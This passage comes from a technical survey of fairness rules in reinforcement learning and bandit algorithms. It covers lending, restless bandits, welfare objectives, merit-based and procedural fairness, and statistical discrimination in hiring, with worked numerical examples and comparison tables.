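Wen and colleagues separate the lender's profit from what applicants receive. Under their rule, the average outcome over an episode, such as the number of loans, may differ between majority and minority by at most ε. The lender first gives everyone the same chance of a loan, whatever their state, which satisfies the rule however loans and refusals change the applicants. The lender then estimates these effects and switches to the best policy whose gap in the estimated model is at most ε/2. The first phase is long enough to ensure that this policy's real gap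 is at most ε.

For S states, A actions, episodes of T steps and rewards of at most 1, the trial phase has

N₀ = 128 T² S² ln(2S²A/δ) / (λ² ε²)

episodes, where λ is the smallest share of rounds that the trial policy spends on any action in any state. This is polynomial, but it is not small. With 20 states, two actions, episodes of ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it comes to at least 8.5 trillion episodes. That is the best case, in which all 40 combinations of state and action are equally common.

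The regret of order N^(2/3) comes from balancing two losses. The trial phase adds regret on the order of 1/ε², and each later episode adds at most ε. Setting ε = N^(−1/3) makes both totals of order N^(2/3). The corollary has ε = N^(−2/3), which must be a slip, because the trial phase would then be longer than the whole run.

Wen and colleagues also used American credit score data to simulate a lender, setting some of the parameters by hand. These are their results for demographic parity.

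| Policy | Lender's reward | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule, race ignored | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Parity, ignoring how decisions change applicants | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Parity with a tolerance of 0.1, taking these changes into account | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same chance for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

The fair policy in the third row costs the lender almost nothing. The policy in the last row, which is the type the lender uses in the trial phase, costs about 4 percent. However, if the average loan is profitable, the lender may do best in this phase by lending to everyone. It would then never observe the effect of a refusal, λ would be zero, and the theorem would not apply. To learn that effect, the lender has to refuse some people at random.

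#### Caution or leniency under uncertainty

Satija and colleagues' algorithm for systems with finitely many states uses a confidence set instead of a trial phase of fixed length. It assumes the highest plausible reward, which leads it to explore, and the largest plausible fairness gap. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and a policy's estimated gap is 0.03. If the estimate may be off by 0.05, the learner may use the policy, because the largest plausible gap is 0.08. If it may be off by 0.1, the gap could be 0.13, so the learner can't use the policy yet. With high probability, the gap stays within the tolerance in every episode. The learner must start from a policy already known to be fair, since it has no data in the first episode.

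Deng and colleagues require either statistical parity or equality of opportunity at each step of an episode. Their algorithm adds an exploration bonus to the estimated rewards, then looks for the best policy whose estimated gap between groups is below a limit. The limit has to be loose enough for the best fair policy to pass despite errors in the estimates, so it starts loose and tightens as data accumulate. Unlike FairBandits, which treats people alike while it is uncertain, this algorithm therefore allows larger differences between groups when its estimates are uncertain.

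The early limit allows nearly anything. The experiment by Deng and colleagues has ten states, two actions and eight steps per episode. With δ = 0.05, the formula puts the limit on the gap between the groups' acceptance rates above 1 until the learner has seen each action in each state roughly 270,000 times in each group. The gap can never exceed 1, so until then the rule forbids nothing. After that, the violation shrinks slowly, and reducing it to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many episodes.

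The bounds also rest on strong assumptions. The training data must show whether each person was qualified, but real lenders do not observe this for people they refuse. Every state must be reachable from every other in a single step, with at least some fixed probability. Finding the best policy in each episode is a type of problem that is NP-hard in general, so the bound on episodes does not limit computing time. In simulations based on credit scores of Black and White Americans, the method achieved smaller gaps at a given reward than adding a penalty for unfairness, but the solver used relaxed versions of the problems and a 300-second limit.

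### Guaranteed shares in restless bandits

In a *restless bandit*, each arm has a state that changes whether or not the learner chooses the arm. For example, a clinic can call five of its 20 patients each week, and a patient may stop following the treatment while the clinic is busy with others. A learner that maximizes only the total result might never call some patients.

Wang and colleagues require the learner to choose each arm in at least a minimum share of rounds in the long run. With five calls per round for 20 patients, the highest share that every patient can be guaranteed is one quarter. This minimum doesn't depend on merit. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes rules against discrimination from rules for allocating resources, which are common in computer networks. Minimum shares can serve either purpose.

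Their algorithm, Fair-UCRL, works in episodes.

1. For each arm, collect all MDPs whose transition probabilities lie within a confidence margin of the observed frequencies. Raise the estimated rewards by the same margin.
2. Among these models, find the most favourable one and the best plan for it that meets the minimum shares. To make this computable, the plan has to respect the number of places only on average.
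3. Give each arm an index, which is the proportion of the time in its current state during which the plan would choose it.
4. In each round, choose the arms with the highest indices, up to the number of places.

For N arms with S states and A actions each, the reward regret and each arm's shortfall after T rounds are both of the order √(SANT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The shortfall bound also includes constants and the time an arm takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. The shortfall per round therefore tends to zero, but an arm may get less than its share for a long time.

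The first simulation runs 300 arms, each with six states and two actions, for 25,600 rounds, so √(SANT) is 9,600. The arms with the highest guarantee, 30 percent, should receive 7,680 choices. This is less than 9,600, so the theorem would allow them to receive none. The algorithm did better than that. One type of arm was still below its share after about 6,500 rounds, but all three types later reached theirs.

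A variant called G-Fair-UCRL removes the violation. At the start of each episode, it chooses every arm as often as its share requires, then follows the index. In the same simulation, these required choices take up 96 of the 160 rounds in each episode. The learner can do this from the start because counting choices requires no knowledge of rewards or transitions.

Shares that depend on merit are harder to guarantee. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) studies choosing arms in proportion to their merit. When there are several places per round, this rule may be impossible to satisfy. If three patients have merits of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and there are two places, the first patient would need a probability of 1.8. Because the learner has to estimate merit, the guarantee is stated in terms of "fairness regret", which measures how far the learner has deviated from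 the fair shares.

### Fairness as the goal of learning

We can change the learner's objective instead of restricting its choices. Eaton and colleagues maximise the reward of the group that receives the least. Under the policy that achieves this, every group does at least as well as it would under any policy that gives all groups the same reward. For example, if one policy gives two groups rewards of 4 and 4 and another gives them 5 and 9, requiring equal rewards would select the first, although both groups do better under the second.

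Eaton and colleagues also protect overlapping groups. Equal treatment by race and by sex does not guarantee equal treatment of, say, Black women. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about a million combinations, too many to check one by one. They treat the problem as a game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the regulator gives extra weight to the groups that are doing badly, and the learner solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reweighted rewards. The average of the learner's policies approaches the best solution.

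If the states can be listed and there is an efficient way to find the worst-off group, the time this takes does not depend on the number of groups. The learner can solve each problem in the game with an algorithm such as E³ or R-MAX. But those algorithms explore without regard to fairness, so they don't protect the people who meet the system during training.

The final result is a probability distribution over policies that meets the requirements on average, but a single policy drawn from it may violate them badly. Eaton and colleagues suggest penalising every shortfall without letting surpluses elsewhere offset it.

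Two other papers build the welfare of several people into E³ itself. *Nonlinear Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Provable Guarantees* (Peng and Fain, 2023) extends it to goals that depend nonlinearly on accumulated rewards, including many measures of fairness. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) develops E⁴, the "equitable" E³, which builds on a fair version of KWIK learning.

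Cousins and colleagues also explain why the rule of Jabbari and colleagues does not carry over to a welfare goal. Whether an action is a mistake then depends on the rest of the policy, so actions have no fixed merit by which to rank them. For example, giving today's bonus to Anna may be right if Ben will get tomorrow's, but wrong if Anna will get that one too.

The choice of welfare measure also matters. Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, propose four axioms that lead to Nash welfare, the product of everyone's rewards. It ranks rewards of 4 and 4 (product 16) above rewards of 2 and 7 (product 14), although the second pair has a higher total. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses confidence intervals to learn policies for a family of such measures. Its regret bound shows that the average welfare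 loss tends to zero, but does not protect anyone in a particular episode.

*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) computes several group and individual fairness measures over time and lets decision-makers choose among policies with different trade-offs. In its tests on hiring and fraud detection, policies that were fair to groups were not always fair to individuals, and vice versa.

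### What the polynomial bounds depend on

The answer to Jabbari and colleagues' question is thus yes for some rules about groups, partly because the rule changed and partly because Wen and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both rule out states that are hard to reach. Deng and colleagues assume that any state can follow any other with a probability of at least C, so a learner that chooses at random reaches any given state within 1/C rounds on average.

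Under such assumptions, the rule of Jabbari and colleagues would not require exponential time either. The learner could hold a lottery in every state until it had estimated all the rewards and transitions, then compute the Q\* values from this model and remove the actions whose values are clearly more than α below the best. It would not have to wait for a random trajectory to follow the optimal policy for 44 rounds. This would take time polynomial in the number of states and actions, 1/α, 1/(1 − γ) and 1/C.

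Where random play does not reach every state, a fairness rule about groups can still allow fast learning. Take the row of 20 states in which a learner that chooses actions by coin toss needs about a million steps to reach the end. Suppose that members of two groups each start at the beginning, and that the learner is told the row is the same for both. It can send everyone straight ahead and observe the last state after 19 steps. Both groups receive the same reward, so parity holds in every round. Parity allows this because it protects the people who move along the row. The rule of Jabbari and colleagues instead protects the people the two actions stand for, so the learner may not favour one action without evidence.

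All these bounds also grow with the number of states, which is a problem for a lender who describes applicants by many features. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) replaces the number of states in the bound with the dimension d of a simpler description that the algorithm learns from data. It covers general limits on average outcomes, such as a minimum average reward for a group. The regret after K episodes is of order K^(3/4), so reducing the average regret per episode to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many episodes. The algorithm may violate the limit while it learns.

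A lender can also avoid experimenting on people by learning only from old records. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a fairness rule that requires each decision to be the same as if the person had belonged to another group. Its bounds on lost reward and on unfairness both tighten with more records, as long as the estimates of what would have happened to the person in the other group also improve. But the records contain only the consequences of past decisions, which may or may not have been fair.

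## Choosing another rule when this one costs too much

Under Joseph and colleagues' rule, a lender with a hundred closely spaced categories may have to draw lots for centuries, and a learner whose options form a circle has to draw lots forever. Researchers have proposed several other rules for one-step choices. Some compare applicants by something other than merit, and others limit how much a difference in merit may count.

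Few of these rules reduce the lender's losses in the long run. The original rule causes losses only while the lender is learning, but most of the alternatives require it to keep choosing weaker applicants even when it knows every applicant's merit. The papers usually measure regret against the best policy that obeys their own rule, so their regret bounds leave out this permanent loss.

### Shares that match merit

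Suppose two categories have merits of 0.51 and 0.49. With δ = 0.05 and observed averages equal to the merits, FairBandits chooses between them at random for about 294,000 rounds. Then their confidence intervals separate, and the second category's chance of being chosen drops from 50 percent to zero, although its merit is only 0.02 lower.

Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, object that the original rule lets a slightly better group win every time and also permits a lottery when one group is much better. They propose two requirements instead.

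- *Smooth fairness* means that groups with similar rewards have similar chances.
- *Calibrated fairness* means that a group's chance equals the probability that it would do best if we drew one outcome from every group and settled ties by lot.

In the example, the probability that the first category repays and the second defaults is 0.51 × 0.51, or about 0.26. The probability that both have the same outcome is about 0.50, and half of this is added to the first category's chance. The first category's calibrated chance is therefore 51 percent, and the second's is 49 percent.

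The algorithm begins by choosing among all groups by lottery. The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound determines how long the lottery lasts, which is at most 9 ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) observations per group for an accuracy ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is at most about 1,660 observations per group. The algorithm then draws a merit for each group from that group's current posterior distribution, simulates one outcome from each merit, and chooses the group with the best simulated outcome. With probability at least 1 − δ, two groups' chances of being chosen differ in every round by at most twice the difference in their merits plus 2ε. For merits of 0.51 and 0.49 and ε = 0.1, that limit is 24 percentage points.

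Exact calibration is impossible while the merits are unknown, so Liu and colleagues bound the fairness regret, which here is the sum of all groups' shortfalls from their calibrated chances. They estimate that the lottery adds regret on the order of k²/ε² and the later rounds add on the order of εT. Choosing ε to make these two terms equal gives a total of order (kT)^(2/3).

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, make chances proportional to merit directly:

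chance of arm i = f(μᵢ) / [f(μ₁) + … + f(μ_k)].

The designer chooses the increasing function f. With f(μ) = μ, the two categories again get 51 and 49 percent. With f(μ) = e^(10μ), they get 55 and 45 percent, so a steeper f brings the result closer to winner-takes-all.

Their algorithm FairX-UCB computes a confidence interval for each arm's merit. It then picks the combination of merits within those intervals that would give the highest expected reward if arms were drawn in proportion to merit, and draws an arm according to those proportions. In the introductory example, the intervals are 0.57 to 0.63 for category A and 0.33 to 0.77 for category B, so the most favourable combination is 0.63 and 0.77. B therefore gets 55 percent of the chances, compared with 50 percent under the original rule and 100 percent under UCB1. If A is actually better, FairX-UCB slightly breaks the original rule here.

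Both the lost reward and the fairness regret are of order √(kT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on fairness regret also grows with the steepness of f and with 1/γ, where γ is the smallest value f can take. Wang and colleagues prove that neither the steepness nor γ can be ignored. If merits are close to zero, a tiny error can change the shares substantially. Merits of 0.001 and 0.002 give shares of 33 and 67 percent, but overestimating the first by 0.001 makes the shares equal.

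These rules suit a platform that promotes albums or articles, where a single winner could drive almost equally good artists out of business, but not a lender who only wants to avoid the long lottery. With merits of 0.51 and 0.49, proportional shares keep losing 0.0098 repayments per round indefinitely, nearly as much as a coin toss would.

Calibration also differs from proportional shares in that it depends on the whole distribution of rewards. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one arm always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The first has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.8, but calibration chooses the second 40 percent of the time because it does better that often. If the second arm instead gave 1.1 with probability 0.6, its average would be 0.66, but calibration would choose it more often than the first. This conflict with the original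 rule can't arise with yes-or-no outcomes such as repayment.

Proportional shares are harder to learn when a learner chooses whole teams and sees only their total result. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* proves that fairness regret is at least of order T^(2/3) in this setting, because the teams that reveal a member's contribution can be unfair choices. Ignoring constants, this is 10,000 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for regret of order √T.

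### Similar people, similar chances

The principle of Dwork and colleagues limits the difference between two people's chances to the distance between them. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung, Kearns and Roth, 2018) drops the assumption that someone can write this distance down. It assumes only an overseer who "knows unfairness when he sees it". After each round, the overseer names the pairs of applicants whom the lender treated too differently, but does not say by how much.

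The distance must be a Mahalanobis distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance after an unknown matrix has stretched, shrunk or mixed the features.

1. Estimate the distance between each pair of applicants.
2. Compute an upper confidence bound for each applicant's merit, using the same ridge regression as RidgeFair.
3. Find the chances that maximise the expected upper bound without exceeding any estimated distance, and draw an applicant.
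4. If the overseer objects to a pair, treat that distance estimate as too large. If a pair's chances differed by exactly the estimated distance and the overseer did not object, the estimate was not too large.

For example, two applicants have upper bounds of 0.8 and 0.7 and an estimated distance of 0.3. The learner gives them chances of 65 and 35 percent. If the true distance is 0.1, the overseer objects, and the learner has to move towards 55 and 45 percent.

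With k applicants and d features, regret over T rounds is of order k²d² log T + d√T. The number of rounds with a violation larger than ε is at most of order k²d² log(d/ε), where k²d² is 400 for two applicants and ten features. This bound does not depend on T, so most rounds of a long run are fair up to ε, but the guarantee does not cover the people in the early rounds.

This rule is the better choice when fairness should not depend on merit. For example, a college may want to ignore differences in expected grades that stem from past discrimination. The original rule cannot express this because it forbids favouring anyone of lower merit. Gillen and colleagues ask how much less information an overseer could reveal. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) takes up their open questions, again with an auditor who identifies violations.

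#### Smooth treatment across all applicants

The overseer compares only people who apply in the same round. A lender that decides on one applicant at a time could therefore accept one person and reject another with almost the same finances the next day. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, require the policy in each round to be smooth over all possible applicants:

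|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

Here p(x) is the chance of taking the first of two actions, such as granting a loan, for someone with features x. The designer chooses L and the distance in advance. The policy may still change from one round to the next as the lender learns.

Suppose credit scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and a loan to someone with score x earns x − 0.5 on average. Without the rule, the lender accepts everyone above 0.5. With L = 5, the best fair policy rejects everyone below 0.4, accepts everyone above 0.6, and raises the chance of acceptance steadily in between. An applicant with a score of 0.45 has a 25 percent chance of acceptance, although such a loan loses money on average. The rule costs the lender about 1.3 percent of its profit.

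With more features, the cut-off becomes a line or surface, and the best chance for people on it varies from place to place. Where many more people are just below the cut-off than just above it, that chance should be lower. The lender has to learn this whole pattern. Regret is therefore of order

√T + T^((d−2)/(d−1)),

where the second term applies from four features on. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while the second term is 10,000 for four features and about 215,000 for ten. Xue and colleagues prove that, for one standard way of measuring distance, no fair learner can do better apart from logarithmic factors.

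Their algorithms obey the rule in every round. When features vary continuously, the learner can follow its best estimates, because the rule already forces it to try both actions near the cut-off. In other cases, the learner builds a confidence set for the unknown weights and searches the set's corners for the most promising fair policy.

### Rank within one's own group

Sometimes merits cannot be compared. A university with three posts to fill may receive applications from mathematicians and biologists, and citation counts mean different things in the two fields. *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection* (Kearns, Roth and Wu, 2017) defines merit as a person's rank within their own population. A mathematician who scores higher than 95 percent of all mathematicians therefore ranks above a biologist who scores higher than 90 percent of all biologists.

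The university sees every applicant's score, but it has only a sample from each field, so it doesn't know the true ranks. Applying the original rule exactly to these ranks works badly, because almost everyone ends up with the same chance. Suppose scores in both fields follow a bell curve with an unknown average, and there are 100 applicants from each. The university then knows each average only to within about a tenth of a standard deviation. A mathematician slightly above the mathematics average may outrank a biologist who is a tenth of a standard deviation further above the biology average, so the rule requires equal chances for the two. The same applies to that biologist and the next mathematician up, and so on between the fields until almost every applicant is included.

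Kearns and colleagues therefore allow a worse candidate's chance of being picked to be up to e^ε times a better one's, or about 1.1 times when ε = 0.1. Their algorithm, FairTop, puts a confidence interval around each candidate's rank, and these intervals are narrower near the top of a group. It scores each candidate by dividing their estimated distance from the top by the width of the interval, adds random noise to the scores, and picks the candidates with the lowest results. If the intervals are correct, errors can make a better candidate's score at most 1 higher than a worse one's before the noise is added, and the noise is large enough to keep the worse one's chance within the e^ε limit.

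If the groups are of similar size m and there are k places, the average loss in rank is of order √k/m. In a simulation with groups of 100 and 50 candidates, 15 places and ε = 10, the loss was about 0.20, meaning the chosen candidates ranked about 20 percentage points too low on average. No candidate was more than 1.56 times as likely to be chosen as a better one, although the guarantee allowed a factor of up to 22,000. Choosing the highest ranks in the sample gave a smaller loss but failed to select the true top 15 in 87 percent of trials.

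*Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues, 2022) studies the harder case in which an employer observes performance only for the people it hires. One candidate from each of K groups applies in every round. The employer must learn both how features predict performance and how performance varies within each group. It uses the first half of its past data to estimate the prediction formula and the rest to estimate each candidate's rank within their group, then hires the candidate whose rank appears highest.

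Confidence intervals do not help here because the employer keeps receiving data on every group without trying to explore. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, so if the groups' candidates are independent, each group has the top-ranked candidate in 1/K of the rounds and none ever drops out. The total loss in rank is of order K³ + √(dT), ignoring logarithms. Because K³ is added to the √T term rather than multiplying it, the loss is about 4,200 with ten groups, ten features and a million rounds.

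Grazzi and colleagues' guarantee covers only this total, so an individual candidate may lose to someone of lower rank. The choice of groups also matters a lot. If only the strongest people from one group apply, a good candidate among them ranks low and loses to a weaker candidate from another group.

### Guaranteed minimum shares

The minimum shares used in restless bandits also work when merits are fixed. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, require that after every round t, the learner has chosen arm i at least rᵢt times, rounded down. Their method works with any bandit algorithm. If any arm is behind its quota, the method chooses the arm furthest behind. Otherwise, the bandit algorithm chooses. The fractions rᵢ must sum to less than 1, and with k arms each must be below 1/(k − 1).

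Confidence bounds affect only the free choices, so the guarantee holds with certainty even if every interval is wrong. With ten arms, a quota of 5 percent each, and merits 0.02 to 0.10 below the best, the quotas reduce expected reward by 0.027 per round, or 27,000 over a million rounds. UCB1's additional loss relative to the best policy that meets the quotas eventually stays below a constant, about 2.3 here. The proof guarantees this only after about 6.3 million rounds, when the quotas alone supply enough data to identify the best arm.

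Small quotas can lose far fewer repayments than the original rule. In the earlier case with a hundred closely spaced categories, the lottery lost 31 million repayments before any category dropped out. Over the same 190 million rounds, a quota of 0.1 percent per category would lose about 3 million, and UCB1's exploration would lose at most about 240,000 more if the merits are evenly spaced.

Housing advertisements are a natural use for quotas. Patil and colleagues cite the US government's lawsuit against Facebook over discrimination in housing advertising, and suggest guaranteeing a share of views for women and for men. But a quota does not prevent long gaps between choices of an arm. In one of their simulations, the learner chose an arm with a 1 percent quota only nine times between rounds 5,000 and 15,000, although 1 percent of those rounds would have been 100. It had chosen the arm so often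 early on that the arm was still above its quota.

### An equal say for those affected

In some problems, every choice affects several people who want different things, as when a town picks a project for all its residents. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, protect the people who have preferences over the arms, not the people the arms represent. Each of the N people controls an equal share, 1/N, of the probability of choosing an arm, and this share may go only to that person's favourite arm or arms. If two of three residents prefer a park and one prefers a library, the park must have a two-thirds chance of being chosen.

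People's favourites are unknown at the start, so for each person the algorithm keeps every arm whose upper confidence bound reaches the lower bound of the arm that currently looks best. It then adds up the chances of each person's remaining arms, and picks the chances that maximise the product of these N totals. It also chooses an arm at random in some rounds, less often over time, so that all the intervals keep narrowing. Caiata and colleagues report that the algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T. Early on, though, everyone's set may contain every arm, and then any division of chances maximises the product.

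Giving everyone an equal say can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose each of three residents values a different project at 1 and the other two residents' favourites at 0, while all three value a fourth project at 0.9. The procedure never chooses the fourth project, so each resident gets an average of 0.33 instead of 0.9. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they value being heard for its own sake. They cite research in which people left court angry because nobody had listened to them, even though the judge had dismissed the case against them. In their experiments, the procedure sacrificed very little total welfare or equality.

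### One example under every rule

Suppose a lender has one loan to give each round, and categories A, B and C have merits of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. Early on, the confidence intervals are 0.70 to 0.90 for A, 0.45 to 0.75 for B and 0.05 to 0.95 for C. C's interval is so wide because older records contain few loans to C. The estimates, which are the midpoints of these intervals, are correct, but the lender cannot know that yet. Late in learning, it knows all three merits.

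Some rules need further facts.

- A and C are at a distance of 0.1 from each other and at a distance of 1 from B, and the learner already knows this.
- Today's applicants from A, B and C rank above 60, 90 and 70 percent of their own groups.
- The minimum share is 10 percent for each category.
- Two of the bank's three partners prefer lending to A, and the third prefers C.

| Rule | Early chances of A / B / C, in percent | Late chances of A / B / C, in percent | Late repayments per 100 loans | When the rule holds |
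|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UCB) | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 80 | – |
| Original rule | 33 / 33 / 33 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 80 | In every round |
| Calibrated fairness | 33 / 33 / 33 | 45 / 30 / 24 | 67 | Smoothness in every round, calibration on average |
| Fairness of exposure | 35 / 29 / 37 | 42 / 32 / 26 | 66 | On average |
| Similarity within a round | 45 / 0 / 55 | 55 / 0 / 45 | 67 | In all but a limited number of rounds |
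| Similarity across all applicants | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 90 | 64 | In every round |
| Group rank, all scores visible | about 33 each | 0 / 100 / 0 | 60 | In every round, up to the factor e^ε |
| Group rank, outcomes seen only after hiring | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 60 | On average |
| Minimum shares | 0 / 0 / 100 | 80 / 10 / 10 | 75 | In every round, for the number of choices |
| Procedural fairness | any division | 67 / 0 / 33 | 70 | In the long run |

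The sixth row differs because the lender decides on each applicant separately. It assumes that the three types are equally common and that a loan is profitable if merit is above 0.55. The row for minimum shares gives long-run proportions in the "late" column because the learner's choice in any single round is deterministic. Guarantees that hold with high probability, such as the original rule's, can still fail in a given run with probability δ.

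Fairness of exposure, similarity within a round and minimum shares all use upper confidence bounds, and all three give C the best chance early on, although C is the worst category. An applicant from A who loses out to C in those early rounds has the same complaint as under an ordinary UCB algorithm. Smoothness alone would not prevent this either, since it limits how large an advantage can be but not who gets it.

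### Combining a rule with the original one

Some of these rules can be made compatible with the original one by treating chained arms alike. For proportional shares, the lender can give every arm in a chain the same share, based on the chain's average estimated merit. In the example, all three categories would start at 33 percent and end at 42, 32 and 26 percent. As long as the intervals are correct, no category ever has a better chance than one of higher merit.

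Minimum shares are compatible with the original rule if the lender guarantees each category a chance instead of a number of loans. Suppose each category has a 10 percent chance in every round, and FairBandits distributes the other 70 percent. The late chances are again 80, 10 and 10 percent, but a better category never has a lower chance than a worse one. The lender also keeps collecting data on categories it has dropped, so it can notice if it dropped one by mistake. Setting different minimum chances would break the original rule whenever a worse category had the larger minimum.

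The similarity rule is harder to reconcile with the original rule. In the table, C gets 45 percent and B gets nothing, although B is better than C, because C is so similar to A that the lender can't favour A without also favouring C. If the lender must also obey the original rule, B's chance must lie between those of A and C. The lender's best option is then to give A 40 percent and B and C 30 percent each, which brings 65 repayments per 100 loans, compared with 63 from a plain lottery.

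Choosing by group rank conflicts with the original rule whenever the highest-ranked applicant has lower merit than another applicant. Replacing merit with rank in the original rule removes this conflict but leads to the near-uniform choice described above. Procedural fairness also conflicts with the original rule unless the partners' preferences happen to follow merit.

A rule can also combine these alternatives. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024) guarantees each group a share of the choices and divides that share among the group's members according to merit. A lender could use such a rule to keep lending to every region while favouring the more reliable borrowers within each.

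## Whether favouring the less-known candidate is unfair

A UCB algorithm tends to prefer little-known candidates. Joseph and colleagues consider this unfair whenever those candidates are not actually better. Some economists who study hiring see it as a remedy, because employers know least about the groups they have seldom hired, so a bonus for uncertainty gives chances to people whom past hiring excluded.

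### How a group can stay underestimated for good

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a labour market in which nobody is prejudiced. Firms arrive one after another, and each hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill in that round. The firms share all their records and predict skill from characteristics such as exam scores. They use a separate linear formula for each of two groups because a letter of recommendation, for example, may need to be read differently in different cultures. The groups are actually identical, but the firms don't know this.

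The minority's formula is based on few hires, so a handful of bad outcomes can make its predictions far too low. Firms then hire from the majority and never discover the error, because they learn nothing more about the minority. Komiyama and Noda call this *perpetual underestimation* if no firm hires a minority worker again after an initial sampling period. A single firm has no reason to experiment, because it would bear the risk while later firms got most of the benefit. The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) groups this model with others in which a society falls into a "learning trap".

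Whether the market escapes perpetual underestimation depends on how many candidates each group sends. With one from each group per round, the majority candidate is sometimes so weak that even an underrated minority candidate looks better, and hiring the minority candidate provides new data. The total loss over N hires is then at most of order √N, ignoring logarithms. But if the majority sends many candidates, at least one of them nearly always looks good. For a model with a single characteristic, Komiyama and Noda prove that with one minority candidate and more than log₂ N majority candidates per round, the probability of perpetual underestimation hardly falls as N grows, so the expected loss rises almost in proportion to N. The threshold is only about 10 majority candidates for a thousand hires and 20 for a million.

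### Subsidies and interview quotas

A government could pay firms to explore, for example by giving a firm the difference between the upper confidence bound and the predicted skill of the worker it hires. Suppose a majority candidate has a predicted skill of 6 and an upper bound of 6.2, while a minority candidate has a predicted skill of 5 and an upper bound of 7. The subsidy is 0.2 for the majority candidate and 2 for the minority candidate. Adding it to predicted skill gives 6.2 and 7, so the firm hires the minority candidate. This subsidy prevents perpetual underestimation, and both the loss and the total subsidy are at most of order √N.

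The payments never stop, however, because some uncertainty always remains. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose a *hybrid mechanism* that ends the subsidy for a candidate once the uncertainty falls below a threshold. By then, ordinary variation among candidates is enough to keep producing new data. The loss is still of order √N, but the total subsidy hardly grows with N.

They also study the Rooney Rule, an interview quota that began in American football and was later adopted in some form by Amazon and Facebook. In their model, a firm interviews two finalists, at least one from each group, and learns more about both before hiring one. An underrated minority finalist can win with a strong interview, and such hires end the underestimation if interviews are informative enough.

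Komiyama and Noda simulate the quota in a market with ten majority and two minority candidates per round. Since the groups are identical, the two best candidates both come from the majority in 68 percent of rounds on average, and the quota excludes one of them. Over 1,000 rounds, the quota led to a larger total loss than no intervention. Lifting it after 100 rounds led to a smaller loss and fairer hiring, so they favour temporary measures.

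Their argument is strong because the groups are identical, so underestimating one is wasteful as well as unfair. They acknowledge that fairness and efficiency would often conflict if the groups differed.

### One company's job applications

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested an uncertainty bonus on a Fortune 500 company's records of 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analytics, from January 2016 to April 2019. The company's recruiters reject about 95 percent of applicants based on the résumé alone, and about one interview in ten leads to a hire.

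Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the 2,617 interviews from 2016 and 2017. The supervised learning algorithm picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The UCB algorithm adds a bonus for applicants whose characteristics are unusual in the data. Each algorithm selected as many people from the 39,947 later applications as the recruiters had interviewed.

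| | Recruiters | Supervised learning | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hires per 100 interviews (estimated for the algorithms) | 10 | 32 | 27 |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants. The UCB algorithm had no instruction to increase diversity, but its inputs included race and gender. When Li and colleagues removed these inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants fell to 14 percent, and the estimated hire rate fell slightly. The Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent. Asian applicants are common in these data, so many of them looked more unusual, because of their education and work history, once race was removed. Who gains from the bonus therefore depends on which characteristics the algorithm uses.

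Li and colleagues also tried supervised learning with a quota that matched the applicant pool. Its estimated hire rate was only about 10 percent. They attribute this to timing, because the quota requires a fixed number from each group in every batch of 100 applicants, however strong or weak that batch is.

#### Judging people whom nobody interviewed

No record shows how the rejected applicants would have done in an interview. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

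1. They looked only at people the company did interview, and compared the top half by UCB score with the top half by a model of the recruiters' preferences. Of those whom only the UCB algorithm favoured, the company hired 17 percent. Of those whom only the recruiter model favoured, it hired 6 percent.
2. They reweighted the interviewed applicants to stand for similar people without an interview. If recruiters interview one in 20 applicants with a certain profile and the algorithm would interview them all, each interviewed one counts 20 times. The hire rates of 32 and 27 percent come from this method. It assumes that recruiters don't detect quality that the data miss, which is plausible because they never meet the applicants at this stage.
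3. They used the company's random assignment of applicants to strict or lenient recruiters. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the people who got past a strict one should do better later, but they did not. Random assignment also reveals the results of borderline applicants, who get an interview only if their recruiter is lenient. The company hired 8.5 percent of those with high UCB scores and 6.3 percent of those with low ones.

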